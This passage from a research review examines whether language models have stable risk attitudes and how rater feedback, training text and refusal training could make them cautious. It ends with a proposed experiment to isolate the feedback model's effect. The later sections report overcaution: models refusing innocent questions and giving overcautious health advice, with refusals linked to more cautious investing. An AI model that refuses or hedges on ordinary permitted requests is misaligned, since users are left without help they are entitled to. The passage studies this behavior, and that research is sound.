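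The two studies reach different conclusions about whether simple models of choice describe reasoning models. Wang and colleagues could predict only 60% of the distilled model's choices, hardly better than chance, while in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* a four-parameter version of prospect theory fits the leading reasoning models almost perfectly. The studies tested different reasoning models, and random lotteries are a harder test than three familiar pairs. Wang and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models often got stuck without giving a final answer. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a conversational model.

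A model can fit people's choices well and still misdescribe their risk attitudes. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, one version of prospect theory gives the human participants a curvature exponent of 0.87 and a weighting parameter of 0.79, both fairly close to 1, which would mean no distortion. Another version fits the same choices about equally well with values of 0.04 and 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion and extreme distortion. According to the paper, the second version confuses loss aversion with decisiveness.

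### Does a model have one attitude to risk?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate a model's caution from its assessment of the situation. Six models and 100 people steered a drone among obstacles, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. At each decision, they rated how dangerous the situation was, then chose one of five actions ranging from cautious to bold. The researchers measured how bold each model was at a given level of perceived danger. This partly addresses the problem of Ana and Ben, who took the same detour for different reasons, but a danger rating may already reflect some of the rater's dislike of risk.

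Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance, so the finding of a stable trait depends on excluding Grok 4. The models also differed less from one another than the people did.

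Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in a portfolio task, but that the estimated preferences changed with the prompt. These results fit poorly with the stable "risk persona" that Ouyang and colleagues describe and with the near-neutral reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Part of the conflict may come from different meanings of "stable". A model's average over 100 shuffled prompts can be steady, and its rank among other models even steadier, while its answer to any one question depends on the wording.

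In a larger study, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models with surveys, lotteries and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to retrain for a new career. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not. Mistral's refusal to bet $10 may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give someone who wants to change jobs.

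### From raters to models

The same study contains the most direct evidence about raters. Fish and colleagues had 254 people describe dilemmas from their own lives and choose between two written responses to each, one from a relatively bold model (Grok 4.20) and one from a relatively cautious model (GPT 5.6 Terra). People who described themselves as more willing to take risks tended to prefer the bold model's responses. Participants' choices between small real-money lotteries again did not predict their preferences.

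Raters' risk attitudes can therefore affect how they compare texts, at least when the texts give advice about their own lives. The two models surely differ in tone as well as boldness, so some participants may have responded to style. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less at stake.

Preference training can teach a model the risk attitude in its labels. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train their six models on the choices of an artificial chooser with prospect theory's value function and a λ of 2.25. The trained models agreed with the chooser on 85% to 93% of new choices. When the researchers trained for other risk attitudes, responses to a broader questionnaire shifted most clearly on financial risks and much less on ethical, social and health risks.

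Together, these findings make it plausible that cautious raters produce somewhat cautious advisers. Such advisers would be copying the raters' caution, not confusing the raters' risk attitudes with their values. To show that a trained model had confused the two, researchers would need to know both what the raters valued and how they treated risk. None of these studies measured the attitudes of the raters whose feedback had trained the models.

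### Other sources of caution

Training text could make a model cautious without any raters. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that pre-trained models already have measurable risk attitudes, and the people who write sample answers for supervised training tend to write like careful professionals. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17% after training on the new text, so the text changed more than its attitude to risk. A more pessimistic model might give bets lower odds of success, which would be a change in its beliefs rather than its attitude to risk.

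Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it more cautious in general. One of Ouyang and colleagues' sample answers is an apology for not helping someone build a bomb. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of their study with 30 models, found that models that more often refused to state their risk attitude also invested less. They estimated that a model that refused all 180 times would invest about $2.20 less of its $10 than one that never refused. *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice, attributes the problem to too much harmlessness training and cites work on models that reject innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral versions trained only on helpfulness or only on honesty also called themselves risk-averse every time.

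The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a bold or a cautious attitude moved the two instruct models' survey scores by 27 to 29 points, compared with the two to four points that separate them from their pre-trained versions. The fully trained Mistral, by contrast, bet nothing whether it was told to love risk, be neutral or avoid risk, and it put slightly more into shares when told to avoid risk than when told to be neutral. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign of deep-seated caution, but it could equally mean that a small model had stopped responding properly to the instruction after training on 178 examples.

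### Isolating the feedback model

A fair test would give copies of one pre-trained model the same supervised training, so that text, refusals and prompts are identical. Raters would compare pieces of advice about choices with stated odds, such as whether to take a detour or risk a crash. They would also say how likely they think the crash is, how willing they are to take risks, and which advice they would want at other odds.

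The researchers would then train two reward models on the same comparisons. Both would score the possible outcomes of each piece of advice. One would average these scores using the stated odds, as the standard model does, and the other would apply CPT's decision weights and loss aversion. If the rest of the training is identical, any difference between the two resulting advisers comes from the feedback model. A third adviser, trained with an ordinary reward model that scores the text as a whole, would show whether the problem arises with the method developers actually use. A fourth, trained without the preference stage, would show how cautious the model already was.

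Training at different odds would distinguish a misreading of raters from general caution. Suppose one group of copies learns only from comparisons with a 1% chance of a crash, another learns only from comparisons with a 50% chance, and each then gives advice at the other's odds. If the standard reward model misreads raters as in the crash example, the first group should be more cautious than the raters at 50%, and the second less cautious than the raters at 1%. Cautious training text and refusal training would instead push both groups in the same direction.
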